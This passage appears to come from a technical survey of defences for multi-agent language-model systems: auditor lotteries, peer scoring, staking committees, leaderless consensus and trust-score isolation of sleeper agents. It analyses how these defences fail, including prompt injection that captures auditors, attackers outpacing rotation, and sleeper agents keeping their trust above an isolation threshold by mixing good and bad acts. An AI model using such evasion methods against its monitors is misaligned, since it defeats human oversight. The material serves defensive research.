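Requiring three auditors to agree unanimously makes a false output about a tenth as likely to pass as under a majority vote of the same three. However, corrupt auditors can then send two thirds of all audits to the full panel, which makes the system slow and expensive to run. This does little damage to the system's integrity, but it can reduce availability.

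Suppose instead that the company picks one auditor at random and keeps it for 1,000 audits. There is a 30% chance that every audit is corrupt and a 70% chance that none is. If the company picks a new single auditor each time, about 300 of the 1,000 audits will be corrupt. The average is 300 either way. Likewise, a group of three that the company draws once and keeps has a 2.1% chance of being corrupt throughout, so it averages 21 corrupt audits in 1,000, the same as groups redrawn each time. The average falls from 300 to 21 because three auditors must agree, and redrawing them does not change it.

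Redrawing the group for each audit spreads the risk, so it is very unlikely that every audit is corrupt but likely that a few are. Over 100 audits, the chance of at least one entirely corrupt group is about 88% with a new draw each time and 2.1% with one permanent group. If a single false payment could ruin the company, redrawing may look like the worse choice.

The risk then depends largely on how many attempts the attacker gets. If the system draws the auditors only after a worker has committed to its output, and removes the worker the first time the panel blocks it, a captured worker has a single attempt with a 2.1% chance of success. If the worker can keep trying without penalty, it will probably succeed eventually.

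### When rotation helps

The calculation so far treats the corrupt auditors as a fixed group that the attacker did not choose. Rotation is more useful against an attacker who picks targets. A permanent auditor is an obvious target, so the chance that it becomes corrupt may be much higher than 30%.

Moving the role protects against such an attacker only if it moves faster than the attacker can compromise auditors. If the role moves every hour, an attacker who needs a day to compromise an auditor will be too late, but one who needs a minute will control the role for the remaining 59 minutes. The same limit applies to rotating leaders and to juries like those in DynaTrust.

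An instruction hidden in the text under inspection can take control of a language-model auditor during the audit. Rotating the role more often cannot prevent this, because whichever auditor has the role will read the same text.

The schedule must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who knows who will audit next week has a week to prepare. Captured auditors must not stay captured indefinitely either. If an attacker captures one of the 30 auditors each day and nobody notices, a third of the pool is corrupt by the tenth day, however often the role moves. If the company restores every auditor from a clean copy every five days, the attacker never holds more than about five at a time. This works only if the clean copy lacks the weakness that let the attacker in.

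### Auditors that make the same mistake

The formula for corrupt draws assumes that an honest auditor always recognises a false output. Real auditors miss some false outputs, and auditors that run on the same model may miss the same ones, just as the seven agents all fail together. In that case, the second and third auditors add little.

Even a small overlap in auditors' errors limits how much adding auditors can help. If 2% of false outputs fool every copy of a model, a group of copies will miss at least 2% of false outputs, whether it has three members or 30. The draw in the example produces an entirely corrupt group about as often, but drawing more auditors would make that less likely.

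The light auditors in MAS-Shield's main experiment all ran on Qwen3-14B. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with the smaller Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on mathematics problems under attack fell from 76.7% to 71.7%. At most one auditor in the pool was corrupt, so every group of three had at least two honest members. The drop therefore probably came from false outputs that all the honest members of a group approved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that difficult attacks could exploit blind spots in small models and get past all the light auditors at once.

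Drawing auditors by lot does not solve this problem if the pool contains 30 copies of one model.

### Agents that score one another

Another approach removes the separate auditor and makes each agent check the others. Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, gave every agent a small model that scores messages during a debate. They trained it on more than 100,000 pairs of responses from simulated attacks. The main part of the training minimises this quantity:

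L = −log σ(R(good) − R(bad))

R is the score the model gives a response, and σ converts the difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. L is large when the misleading response scores higher than the good one, so training pushes the scores of good responses above those of misleading ones. Another term compares good responses with reference answers, to make the model less vulnerable to persuasive but false arguments.

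In each round of debate, each agent scores every response and adds the k agents with the lowest scores to its own blocklist. It ignores them from then on, though other agents may still use their responses. No central component controls which agents are excluded, and if one agent's scorer crashes, the other scorers keep working.

Feng and Pan tested the system with eight agents, three of them malicious, over three rounds. Under a persuasion attack, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% by the last round. Under the strongest attacks, it reached 83% to 88%, compared with 97% to 98% without an attack. The scorers added only about 5% to the running time, although the number of scores grows with the square of the number of agents.

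The scorers classified 85.9% to 92.1% of agents correctly, depending on the questions. They wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents and missed 9% to 14% of malicious ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of nearly perfect detection within two rounds.

The blocking rule also needs a good estimate of how many agents are malicious. It always blocks the lowest scorers, even if every agent is honest. With k set to one, a group of eight honest agents could lose up to three members over three rounds.

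Feng and Pan argue that independent detectors would catch colluding agents, but each detector is a copy of the same trained model and reads largely the same debate. A message that gets a high score from one copy will probably get one from all of them, so in this respect the eight agents share a single auditor.

### Segments of reasoning and paid auditors

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking a language model's written reasoning, and a longer version (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends it to teams of agents. It works as follows:

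1. A language model splits the reasoning into segments on five levels, from the overall goal down to individual calculations.
2. The system sends each segment to a suitable type of auditor. Ordinary programs check calculations, language models check most reasoning steps, and people check the hardest ones.
3. It draws a committee at random. Auditors must put down a deposit, called a stake, and those with larger stakes are more likely to be chosen.
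4. Each auditor submits a hash of its vote and reveals the vote itself only after the deadline, so nobody can copy the others.
5. The segment passes if auditors holding about two thirds of the committee's stake approve it. Auditors who disagree with the outcome may lose some of their stake.

Huang, Tan and colleagues tested TRUST on 200 examples of reasoning with known errors, and flipped some of the auditors' votes to imitate corruption.

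| Votes flipped | TRUST | Majority vote | Best single auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| 20% | 63.4% | 61.4% | 60.5% |

TRUST was the most accurate throughout, though its advantage was small. The paper states that the gap widens as corruption increases, but TRUST's lead over majority voting shrank from 3.7 to 2.0 points.

TRUST did less well in a test for bias, where it judged 34.1% of cases correctly and the best single auditor, GPT-OSS-20B, judged 60.9% correctly. GPT-OSS-20B strongly favoured its own reasoning over another model's. The TRUST committee removed this bias, as it was meant to, but was still less accurate than the single auditor.

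The two-thirds threshold can block most valid work when auditors often make mistakes. Huang, Tan and colleagues consider a committee of five people, in which each member has a 10% chance of being malicious and the honest ones are right 70% of the time. At least four must approve. They calculate that this committee passes 84.7% of valid segments, but their own formula gives about 39%. One person drawn from the same group would pass 63%. However, the committee would pass only about 7% of invalid segments, compared with 37% for one person.

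Payments can also reward the wrong behaviour. In the paper's numerical example, an auditor earns 6 units for agreeing with the outcome and may lose 8 for disagreeing. At the highest penalty rate, an honest auditor who is right 70% of the time earns an average of 3 units per segment. If 80% of segments are correct and the committee judges them correctly, an auditor who approves everything without reading it would earn 4. Huang, Tan and colleagues recognise this problem and propose planting segments with known errors to catch such auditors. Planted errors could also help an auditor who notices something the rest have missed, since the system treats that auditor's dissent as a mistake on ordinary segments.

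Splitting the reasoning protects trade secrets because no auditor sees all of it, but it also reduces coverage. Suppose one segment correctly copies an account number from an invoice, and another correctly copies a different number from the supplier's record. Each auditor would approve its own segment, and only someone who read both would notice the mismatch. The longer version acknowledges that errors spanning several segments may go undetected.

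That version also requires a committee's approval before an agent takes a sensitive action, such as transferring money. In its tests, the rate of harmful actions was 0.4%, compared with 8.2% for agents that had no such oversight. The tests do not show whether a single auditor would have done as well.

Some of the system's guarantees depend on the assumptions that auditors' errors are independent, that language-model auditors are never malicious, and that attackers cannot corrupt an auditor partway through a session. An instruction hidden in the reasoning that auditors read could make all three assumptions false at once.

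### Moving the audit instead of the auditor

BRA-Audit, whose four designers also worked on MAS-Shield, changes where audits take place. Before each round, a scheduler chooses a limited number of steps to inspect, called audit points. It gives each step a weight:

w = rounds since the agent's last audit × (1 + number of later steps that depend on it)

An auditor at one point inspects everything that has fed into that point since the previous audit points. The scheduler adds up the weights of the unchecked steps behind every step in the graph, then picks the audit point that reduces this total most. It repeats this until it has used up the budget.

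Suppose the agents in a chain of four steps were all audited in the last round and have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Auditing the second step clears a weight of 4 + 3 = 7 from the records behind each of the two later steps, a total reduction of 14. Auditing the first step gives a reduction of 12, and auditing the third gives 9, so the scheduler picks the second. If the third agent was instead last audited five rounds ago, its weight rises from 2 to 10. Auditing the third step then gives the largest reduction, 17, so the scheduler picks that step.

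In tests with 20% of agents malicious, *BRA-Audit* reports an average score of 0.821 on coordination tasks, compared with 0.441 without a defence and 0.816 without an attack. PeerGuard, in which agents inspect one another every round, scored 0.836 but used more tokens (65,800 compared with 54,500).

With a budget that covered 40% of the candidate steps, choosing audit points with the scheduler scored 0.04 higher than choosing them at random on reasoning problems and 0.08 higher on research tasks. Auditing every step brought only a small further gain on the reasoning problems and none on the research tasks. It raised the false alarm rate from about 5% to 12% on the reasoning problems and from 6% to 16% on the research tasks.

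The scheduler has no random element, so an attacker who knows the graph and the audit history could predict the next audit points. False text would often still reach a later audit, since each audit covers the steps before it and the final result is always audited. But a later audit may come too late to recover a payment. Adding a few random audits would make the schedule harder to exploit but would reduce accuracy somewhat.

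Moving the audit points does not protect the system against a bad auditor. The experiments covered malicious and mistaken workers, but not a captured auditor or scheduler.

### A fixed program inside each agent

*SolidWall*, an anonymous draft, is meant for agents that belong to different organisations and have no common authority. It divides each agent into a language model, which proposes outputs, and a fixed program called the mandatory safety module. The module holds back every proposal until a random committee of other agents approves it. If too few members approve within a time limit, the module rejects the proposal and prompts the model to try again.

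To keep the draw fair, the agents generate a random number together. Each contributes part of a digital signature, and the number can be produced only when enough parts are combined. An attacker with too few parts can neither predict nor influence which agents will serve. Each committee member calculates the probability that the proposal is valid, without writing out an analysis, and votes for it if that probability is high enough.

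Suppose the system draws seven agents from 30, nine of them corrupt, and requires five approvals. Corrupt agents would hold at least five of the seven places in about 1.4% of draws. But three corrupt agents are enough to block good work by refusing to approve it, and at least three would be chosen in about 34% of draws. As with MAS-Shield, protecting integrity makes it easier for corrupt auditors to slow the system down.

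In tests with false information on commonsense questions, SolidWall averaged 87.1% accuracy over five graphs, compared with 68.7% without a defence and 81.8% with a central one. BlockAgents, an older design that uses a blockchain, did slightly better at 88.2%. Two of the five figures for the central defence are identical to those in MAS-Shield's preliminary test, so the two comparisons may not be independent.

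The draft's argument that larger committees make fewer mistakes relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows if each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent. The draft's condition is that "the auditors are sampled independently", but sampling them independently does not make their errors independent if they share a model.

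### The central parts that remain

Each of these designs spreads out some part of the auditing, but still depends on something that all the agents share.

| Design | What it spreads or moves | Central part that remains |
|---|---|---|
| MAS-Shield | The choice of auditors | The source of randomness and the list of auditors |
| SentinelNet | Scoring and blocking | The trained scorer that every agent copies |
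| TRUST | Votes on segments | The model that splits the reasoning and the register of stakes |
| BRA-Audit | The place of each audit | The scheduler and its record of past audits |
| SolidWall | Approval of each output | The safety module's code and the list of members |

Methods like SolidWall's let a group produce random numbers together, so the source of randomness need not be a single machine. The list of auditors is harder to distribute, and an attacker who can add to it can raise the share of corrupt auditors above the limit that a design assumes. TRUST makes this expensive by requiring a stake, but a wealthy attacker could still buy influence, and TRUST warns that stakes may become concentrated among a few large participants.

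SolidWall relies on a trusted safety module inside every agent. Whoever writes or updates the module's code can affect all the agents at once, and an organisation that runs its own agent might be able to alter that agent's copy. However, the module only counts votes and checks signatures, so hidden instructions cannot take control of it. This makes it closer to the secure nodes that the trusted-node theorems assume.

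SentinelNet's scorer and TRUST's splitting model lack this protection because both are language models that read the text under inspection. Replacing a central auditor with a lottery run by ordinary software therefore removes a weakness that would remain if many copies of one model replaced it, although the auditors the lottery selects must still read the same text.

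## Group decisions without a leader

Lotteries and committees spread out the work of checking, but agents also need a way to agree on one answer. In many designs, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. A captured leader has less power than a captured hub because it usually can't get a false answer accepted on its own, but it can waste a lot of time. Some designers therefore rotate the role, and others remove it.

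### Fixed and rotating leaders

Jo describes how two earlier systems use a leader. In BlockAgents, one leader stays in place through several rounds of debate:

1. Agents called workers answer the user's question.
2. Other agents, called evaluators, judge the answers. Each evaluator tries to build a block, an entry for a shared record (a blockchain) that contains its judgements and the workers' rewards.
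3. The first evaluator to broadcast a valid block becomes the leader.
4. The evaluators debate the leader's block, which joins the record if a majority votes for it.
5. If the block has no majority after a set number of rounds, the process starts again with a new leader.

The fastest evaluator becomes leader, so an attacker with better hardware might lead more often than it would if leaders were chosen at random.

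Trusted MultiLLMN uses a different leader in every round. Luo, Sun and colleagues proposed it in *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) to replace the trusted third party that typically picks the best of several models' answers. They regard that third party as a single point of failure. Every model answers the question, and the leader proposes its own answer. According to Jo, the other models vote for the proposal only if they judge it better than their own answer. The proposal passes if it wins more than two thirds of the voting weight in a two-phase vote. Otherwise, the next leader proposes its answer.

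Each model rates the others on answer quality and trustworthiness, and these ratings set the weights of their votes. This limits the influence of weak models, but an attacker could answer well until its weight is high and then start to lie. To save time, Luo and colleagues let only some of the models vote. Each of the others receives the result from one voting model, which is therefore a single point of failure for the models that depend on it.

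### What bad leaders cost

A round fails if a malicious leader proposes an answer that the others reject. Three malicious leaders in a row waste three rounds in a rotating design, but nine in a fixed-leader design that gives each leader three attempts. A wasted round typically delays an ordinary computer network by a fraction of a second, but it can delay agents by minutes because the voters have to call a language model to judge each proposal.

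Long runs of malicious leaders are rare if the order is random. Suppose three of ten agents are malicious, and each agent leads once, in random order, before any leads again. The first leader has a 30% chance of being malicious, but there is only a 1 in 120 chance that the first three all are. On average, the group needs about 1.4 leaders to reach an honest one. As with rotating auditors, this protection depends on attackers not knowing the order in advance.

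Jo also objects that a leader's mediocre answer can win. If agents vote for any proposal that beats their own, the fourth-best of seven answers gets four votes, one from its author and three from the agents with worse answers. That is a majority, so the group never considers the three better answers. A two-thirds rule would still accept the third-best answer.

### Scoring every answer at once

Jo's alternative, DecentLLMs, has no leader. The group considers all the answers in a single round:

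1. The user sends the question to all the workers, who answer it independently.
2. Each worker sends its answer to all the evaluators, using a broadcast method that prevents it from giving different answers to different evaluators.
3. Each evaluator scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or departs from the user's instructions.
4. The evaluators exchange their scores by the same broadcast method.
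5. Each evaluator combines all the scores by a fixed formula and sends the user the answer with the highest result.

Honest evaluators all have the same scores and use the same formula, so they pick the same answer. A fixed rule breaks ties.

The formula has to limit the influence of evaluators who lie. An evaluator's five scores for an answer form a point, Aₖ, in a space with five dimensions. The combined score is the geometric median, which is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' points:

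s = argmin over z of Σ ‖z − Aₖ‖

With only one criterion, this would be the ordinary median. Suppose three honest evaluators give an answer 80, 82 and 85 points, and two liars give it zero. The average is about 49, but the median is 80. If one of the three honest evaluators also gave it zero, the median would fall to zero.

On 100 difficult exam questions, DecentLLMs answered 71 correctly, compared with 64 for a system whose leader needed two thirds of the votes and 50 for one whose leader needed a majority. Jo did not run the two voting systems. Their scores assume that the leader always proposes the worst answer that could still pass, so the real gap is probably smaller. The workers were fairly small models, while the evaluators included much stronger ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, so one strong evaluator choosing alone might have done just as well. Jo did not test this.

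DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds per question regardless of the number of malicious agents, while the time for leader-based designs rose almost linearly with that number. The leader-based times came from a simulation that assumed all the malicious agents led first. A malicious worker can also delay DecentLLMs by staying silent, because the evaluators must allow enough time for the slowest honest worker and can end up waiting for that whole period.

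Jo also added corrupt evaluators to a group of eight honest ones. The corrupt evaluators gave full marks to a malicious worker and zero to everyone else. The group still chose a correct answer with six corrupt evaluators, but with seven it chose the malicious worker's answer, even though eight of the 15 evaluators were honest. The seven probably succeeded because their identical scores pulled the median towards a single point, while the honest evaluators disagreed and their pulls partly cancelled out. Jo recognises that scattered honest scores weaken the method and suggests that evaluators could debate to reduce their differences.

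The honest scores were not very reliable in any case. In one example, the winning answer was correct, but a wrong answer ranked above two other correct ones.

### Agents that cannot agree on a number

Agents can make group decisions without a leader only if every honest agent follows a rule that brings their answers together. Anand and Pappas (2026) found in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that language models may not follow such a rule even when instructed to. They gave 15 honest agents random starting numbers and asked them to agree on any whole number from 0 to 50. In each round, every agent read all the proposals from the previous round and made a new one. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024.

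Without attackers, the agents agreed in only 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the test. In theory, 15 honest agents can withstand up to seven attackers. With six attackers, the agents did not agree in any of 30 runs, and giving them more rounds did not help.

Anand and Pappas then added a filter, similar to the one for sensor networks, that removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent read them. The agents now agreed in nearly every run. The filter does not need an exact count of the attackers. When it removed six proposals from each end, the agents agreed in every run, ten each with four, two and no attackers. Ordinary software around the model can therefore make up for much of the model's unreliability in reaching agreement.

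The filter kept working when attackers made up more than a third of the group. Anand and Pappas explain that this does not contradict the classical bound, which means only that some attacker strategy can defeat the group. Their attackers proposed values towards the ends of the range, which the filter removes. Attackers who stayed among the honest values could have evaded it. The proof of the bound also relies on attackers telling different agents different things, but these attackers sent the same proposal to everyone.

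### Filtering answers instead of numbers

Answers to a mathematics problem have no meaningful highest or lowest value, so a filter has to rank them in some other way. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* proposes Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. An agent first answers the question and gives its own answer a score from 0 to 1. It then repeats these steps:

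1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. It scores each neighbour's answer, ignoring any confidence that the neighbour claims.
3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the F lowest, where F is the largest number of bad neighbours the designers expect.
4. It gives its model the remaining answers and their scores, and asks it to improve its own answer or keep it.

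Suppose an agent scores its own answer at 0.7 and its neighbours' answers at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. If F is three, it discards the three lowest-scoring answers and keeps the one scored 0.6.

The communication graph must be (F + 1)-robust, in the sense that LeBlanc and colleagues used for repeated averaging. This ensures that every agent has at least one answer left after filtering, and that information from at least one agent can still reach all the others even if every agent ignores F neighbours. A complete graph of seven agents meets this condition for F = 3, although it can withstand only two Byzantine members under the stricter conditions for agreement. SAC can allow a third because it does not guarantee that the agents will agree.

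It does not guarantee a correct answer either. If the agent doing the filtering is reliable, each answer it keeps scores at least as high as some reliable agent's answer. But the scores come from the agent's own model, which may rate a persuasive false answer higher than a correct one. The guarantee can also fail for a weak agent. If it scores its own wrong answer at 0.3, it will keep a liar's answer that it scores at 0.4, because the filter removes only answers that score below its own. An overconfident agent may instead discard correct answers and remain wrong.

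The experiments compared SAC with CP-WBFT, an earlier method that relies on agents' reports of their own confidence. Most tests used four strong agents, two weak ones and one attacker, which gave wrong answers and claimed complete confidence. The HMMT test used four strong agents and three attackers. The table gives results for complete graphs. The last two columns show how often a majority of the honest agents reached the right answer.

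| Questions | One strong agent at the start | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | 81% | 49.0% | 78.0% |
| MATH-500 | 68% | 47.2% | 74.6% |
| Commonsense, 30 questions | 83% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 74% | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 100% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

SAC clearly limited the damage, but the agents may not have gained much from talking to one another. In the HMMT test, which used the recent model GPT-5.6 Sol, all four honest agents solved every problem before they exchanged any messages. A majority vote at that point would have been right every time and needed only seven model calls, whereas SAC used 91 calls and scored 93.3%. Discussion was more useful on MATH-500, where the weak agents' accuracy rose from 42% to 55% and the strong agents' from 68% to 72%.

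The attackers replayed wrong answers from a weak model and did not try to write answers that would score well. Attackers who adapted to the scoring would be a harder test.

### Six malicious agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the original study of CP-WBFT, reports that a group can give reliable answers even when six of its seven agents are malicious. The classical limit requires fewer than one third of agents to be malicious, but according to the paper, language-model agents often exceed it.

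The method depends on a confidence probe, which estimates how likely an agent's answer is to be right. In one version, the agent states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. The other version records the activity in one layer of the model as it writes the answer and averages it over the whole answer. It then compresses the roughly 4,000 resulting numbers to 256 and passes them to a simple classifier trained on right and wrong answers. The best classifiers were correct about 85% of the time on mathematics and 93% to 95% of the time on safety questions.

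Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour has higher confidence. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and counts supporters only to break ties. One agent with a confidence of 0.95 can therefore outweigh six at 0.9, which helps when a good agent is outnumbered by bad ones but also lets a single liar override six honest agents.

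Zheng and colleagues tested each version on ten mathematics problems and ten safety questions, many of which sounded dangerous but were harmless, such as how to kill someone in a video game. The version that reads internal activity answered every question correctly in every graph. The version that prompts for a number got 90% to 100% of the mathematics problems right, but 20% to 40% of the safety questions.

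The six "malicious" agents ran on a weaker model and received the same helpful instructions as the honest agent. They did not lie, work together, send different answers to different neighbours or otherwise try to do harm. The researchers picked questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. Even so, in the mathematics tests with stated confidence, the "malicious" agents must have answered at least half the questions correctly to produce the reported averages.

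These agents also made no attempt to influence the probes. A real attacker could claim a confidence of 1.0. When *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested this with seven agents, including one attacker and two weak agents, average accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 69.0% to 14.3% in a complete graph. That test covered only stated confidence. Internal activity is harder to fake if a trusted party runs all the models, but that party is then a trusted anchor. An attacker who runs its own agent could report any internal activity.

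How much an agent depends on others also varies with the task. In the generals' problem, a lieutenant cannot work out the commander's order alone and has to rely on messages. An agent that can solve a mathematics problem by itself can be right however many of the others are wrong. Payments are closer to the generals' problem, because an agent cannot work out a supplier's account number by reasoning and has to rely on other agents or records for it.

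The classical bound concerns whether honest agents can agree with one another. With six of the seven agents malicious, only one was honest, so this experiment could not have contradicted the bound.

The results do support one of the arguments for a central agent. In an earlier test without the probes, a star with the strong agent at the hub got 90% of the safety questions right. With a weak agent at the hub and the strong one at the edge, it got 10%. A good hub can protect a group of mostly bad members, as in the theorems about trusted nodes, if the designers know which agent to put there.

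### Different words for the same answer

Classical agreement methods check whether messages match byte for byte. A group with up to f bad members can accept a value once 2f + 1 members have signed exactly the same text, because at least f + 1 of the signers must be honest. But honest language-model agents often word the same answer differently, and each wording has a different hash.

One solution is to sign only a short verdict, such as "supported". However, the record then omits the agents' reasons, so two groups could reach the same verdict for incompatible reasons and produce identical records.

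Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, tried to certify the reasoning too. Their system groups the agents by verdict, and another model turns each agent's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that defines a direction. Texts with similar meanings should have similar directions. The system then looks for at least 2f + 1 agents in the largest group whose embeddings lie within about 37 degrees of a central one. If it finds them, it calculates a typical embedding and rounds the numbers so that every honest agent should get the same result to sign. If not, the agents may sign only the verdict or reach no decision.

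Rounding does not always produce identical bytes. When the embedding model was run again on the same texts, the numbers differed by up to 0.00000036. If a number lies close to a rounding boundary, a difference this small can change the rounded value and therefore the whole hash.

The greater difficulty is that honest agents' texts vary so much. In a test on ten climate claims, a tenth of the honest texts were more than 57 degrees from the centre. Attackers kept the majority's verdict but corrupted the reasoning, and their typical texts were only 33 to 49 degrees away. Any limit loose enough to keep 90% of the honest texts would also admit a typical attack. The system reached a decision in every round of this test, and every decision included corrupted reasoning.

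Xu and Ounis got better results with a much simpler measure, which counts how many words each text shares with those used by most of the other agents. In a larger test, with limits that wrongly flagged 5% of honest texts, word counting caught 38% to 80% of attacks, depending on the type, while the embeddings caught at most 8%. Counting words also gives exactly the same result on every computer. But an attacker could probably defeat this measure by reusing the honest agents' words to say something different.

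Restricting what agents may write did more to reduce the variation between honest texts. Limiting answers to six words brought the typical honest answer from about 25 degrees from the centre to about one degree, while attacks stayed at 38 to 39 degrees. This test used only eight claims. Most of the short honest answers were nearly identical strings, so comparing the text directly would have worked about as well as using an embedding.

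The embeddings may still be useful for later audits. A company might delete its agents' texts for privacy reasons and keep only the signed record. If an auditor then received one faithful summary and one with altered reasoning or scope, comparing both with the recorded embedding would identify the altered one about 74% of the time. A hash would do no better than guessing, because even a faithful summary has a different hash from the original. But at a threshold that flagged 5% of faithful summaries, the embedding comparison flagged only 21% of altered ones.

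### Agreement on a wrong answer

A signed agreement can mean several different things. Xu and Ounis separate four guarantees:

- All honest agents hold the same record.
- Enough agents signed the record to include at least f + 1 honest ones.
- The recorded reasoning is close to that of the honest agents in the group that supports it.
- The verdict is the one that more honest agents chose than any other.

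A record can meet the first three conditions and still have the wrong verdict, as happened in one of their tests. Five honest agents found the evidence for a claim insufficient, while three other honest agents thought it supported the claim. Two attackers voted with the three, tying the vote at five each. The system broke ties in favour of "support", so it certified the honest minority's view, with valid signatures and similar reasoning.

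Requiring a lead of at least one vote prevents this particular attack. To guarantee that the verdict matches the honest agents' most common choice, the lead must be larger than the number of attackers. With two attackers and a lead of three, the winning verdict is still ahead by one vote without the attackers' votes. Under this rule, the group reached a decision on 72% of claims, down from 88%, and on 64%, down from 92%, when the attackers could read the honest answers first.

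Requiring agents to have similar reasoning as well as the same verdict would not make the verdict safer. In a group of ten with two attackers, the corresponding guarantee needs seven agents that meet both conditions. At most three agents can then disagree, so the verdict leads by at least four votes, and counting votes would have been enough.

Even a perfect count of the honest votes does not establish the truth. On 14 of the 50 claims in the main test, the honest agents' most common verdict differed from the reference answer, sometimes because the evidence they received did not support that answer. The experiment by Anand and Pappas shows the difference between agreement and truth more simply, since any number counted as a success if all the agents chose it.

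Honest agents can also agree to do something harmful. If a fraudster has changed both an invoice and the supplier's record, seven honest agents may all approve the false account number. Removing the leader does not help, because the agents already agree. In the study by Hagag and colleagues, the agents that completed harmful requests were also working as designed.

Methods that protect a group from one dishonest agent may also make it ignore the only agent that notices a real danger. The geometric median gives little influence to an evaluator whose scores are far from the rest, whether that evaluator is corrupt or the only one to have spotted a fraud. In SAC, agents may discard a correct warning because they score it below their own answers. A company could instead let any agent stop a payment until a person has checked it, but then one captured agent could stop every payment.

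## Rerouting around compromised agents and replacing them

Filters, medians and votes let a group reach a decision while its bad members stay in place, whereas rerouting and replacement act on the bad members directly. Even a system whose graph is optimised in advance, as in ResMAS, keeps relying on an agent after it has obviously failed.

Deciding when to act is difficult because a system that acts on weak evidence will disconnect honest agents, but waiting for strong evidence gives an attacker more time.

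### Trust scores and clean replicas

DynaTrust is a defence against sleeper agents, which behave well until a particular trigger appears and build up a good reputation in the meantime. Li and colleagues designed it to check each instruction that one agent sends to another:

1. A small language model, the fast auditor, estimates how likely the instruction is to be harmful. Clearly harmless instructions go straight through.
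2. Anything else goes to a jury. The system picks agents whose roles suit the subject and whose trust scores are high enough.
3. Each juror gives the instruction a risk score from 0 to 1 and states its own confidence. A risk score above 0.85 counts as a vote to block.
4. The system weights each vote by the juror's trust score multiplied by its confidence, and passes or blocks the instruction accordingly.
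5. The verdict raises or lowers the sender's trust score.
6. If the score falls below 0.3, the system creates a replica with the same role but without the old agent's memory. It connects the replica to the old agent's neighbours and removes all of the old agent's channels.

Suppose three jurors have trust scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 and state confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0. Multiplying trust by confidence gives their votes weights of 0.81, 0.54 and 0.50, so the first juror holds 44% of the total. The third juror has the lowest trust score but almost as much weight as the second because it claims to be certain, and a dishonest juror could gain weight the same way by overstating its confidence.

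An agent's trust score is:

T = α / (α + β)

Here α measures the evidence that the agent behaves safely, and β measures the evidence that it does not. A safe verdict adds a weight to α, and this weight is larger for more critical tasks. An unsafe verdict adds the same weight times a large penalty factor to β, so trust falls much faster than it rises.

Suppose an agent has α = 10 and β = 1, which gives it a trust score of 0.91, and each unsafe act adds 5 to β. Its score falls to 0.63 after the first unsafe act, then to 0.48, 0.38 and 0.32 after the next three. The fifth lowers it to 10/36, or 0.28, and the system isolates the agent.

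A long record of good behaviour delays isolation. If the same agent had started with α = 100, it could have committed 46 unsafe acts and stayed connected. This is a weakness in a defence against sleeper agents, which are the attackers most likely to have such a record.

An agent can also avoid isolation indefinitely by mixing good and bad behaviour. If each safe act adds 1 to α and each unsafe act adds 5 to β, trust settles above 0.3 as long as fewer than about 32% of the agent's acts are unsafe. A penalty of 20 instead of 5 would lower that limit to about 10%.

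Isolating a compromised agent late does less harm if the jury blocks each of its harmful instructions in the meantime. But when the auditors miss one, that instruction goes through and the agent's trust score rises.

In a case study by Li and colleagues, a sleeper agent made 20 attacks over 100 turns. Its trust score dropped sharply at attacks such as those at turns 7 and 34, but partly recovered between them. The system isolated the agent only at turn 69, when its score fell to 0.226. The replica that replaced it reached a score of about 0.95 within three turns and blocked a new attack at turn 89.

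### What false alarms cost

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of coding agents, using four agent frameworks and five language models. Some of the agents were attackers, and the tests included five harmless tasks for every attack. The researchers also tested a stricter policy that isolated an agent the first time it failed a check.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks completed |
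|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | None | 85.4% |
| Immediate isolation | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

AgentShield (an earlier name for MAS-Shield) blocked only 48.7% of attacks. Li and colleagues say this is because it checks each interaction separately, so an attacker can spread a harmful plan over several steps that each look acceptable.

Immediate isolation blocked slightly more attacks than DynaTrust but wrongly flagged many more harmless tasks. With 1,000 harmless tasks and 200 attacks, immediate isolation would block about 190 attacks and wrongly flag 153 harmless tasks, while DynaTrust would block about 185 attacks and wrongly flag 22 harmless tasks.

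Attacks are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in this test. With one attack for every 1,000 harmless tasks, even DynaTrust would raise about 22 false alarms for each real attack. The trust score keeps most of these false alarms from doing lasting damage, because one flagged task is not enough to disconnect an agent with a good record.

The harm from a false alarm, like the harm from a crash, depends on the agent's job. A replica limits the harm by taking over the same role. But a replica of the payment agent would start without the old agent's memory, so it might not know which invoices in a half-finished batch the old agent had already paid.

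Li and colleagues also tested DynaTrust with parts removed. The fast auditor alone blocked fewer than 10% of attacks. The jury alone blocked 29% to 50%, depending on the framework and model, and wrongly flagged up to 22% of harmless tasks. The full system blocked 85% to 99%, compared with 75% to 88% for a version without trust scores that change with each agent's past behaviour.

None of these versions removed only the isolation and replacement of agents, so the experiment can't show how much repairing the graph contributed. Most of the benefit may have come from blocking individual instructions, which a fixed graph would also allow. DynaTrust also still has a central component, and Li and colleagues list verification without a central coordinator as future work.

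### Detecting attackers from their messages

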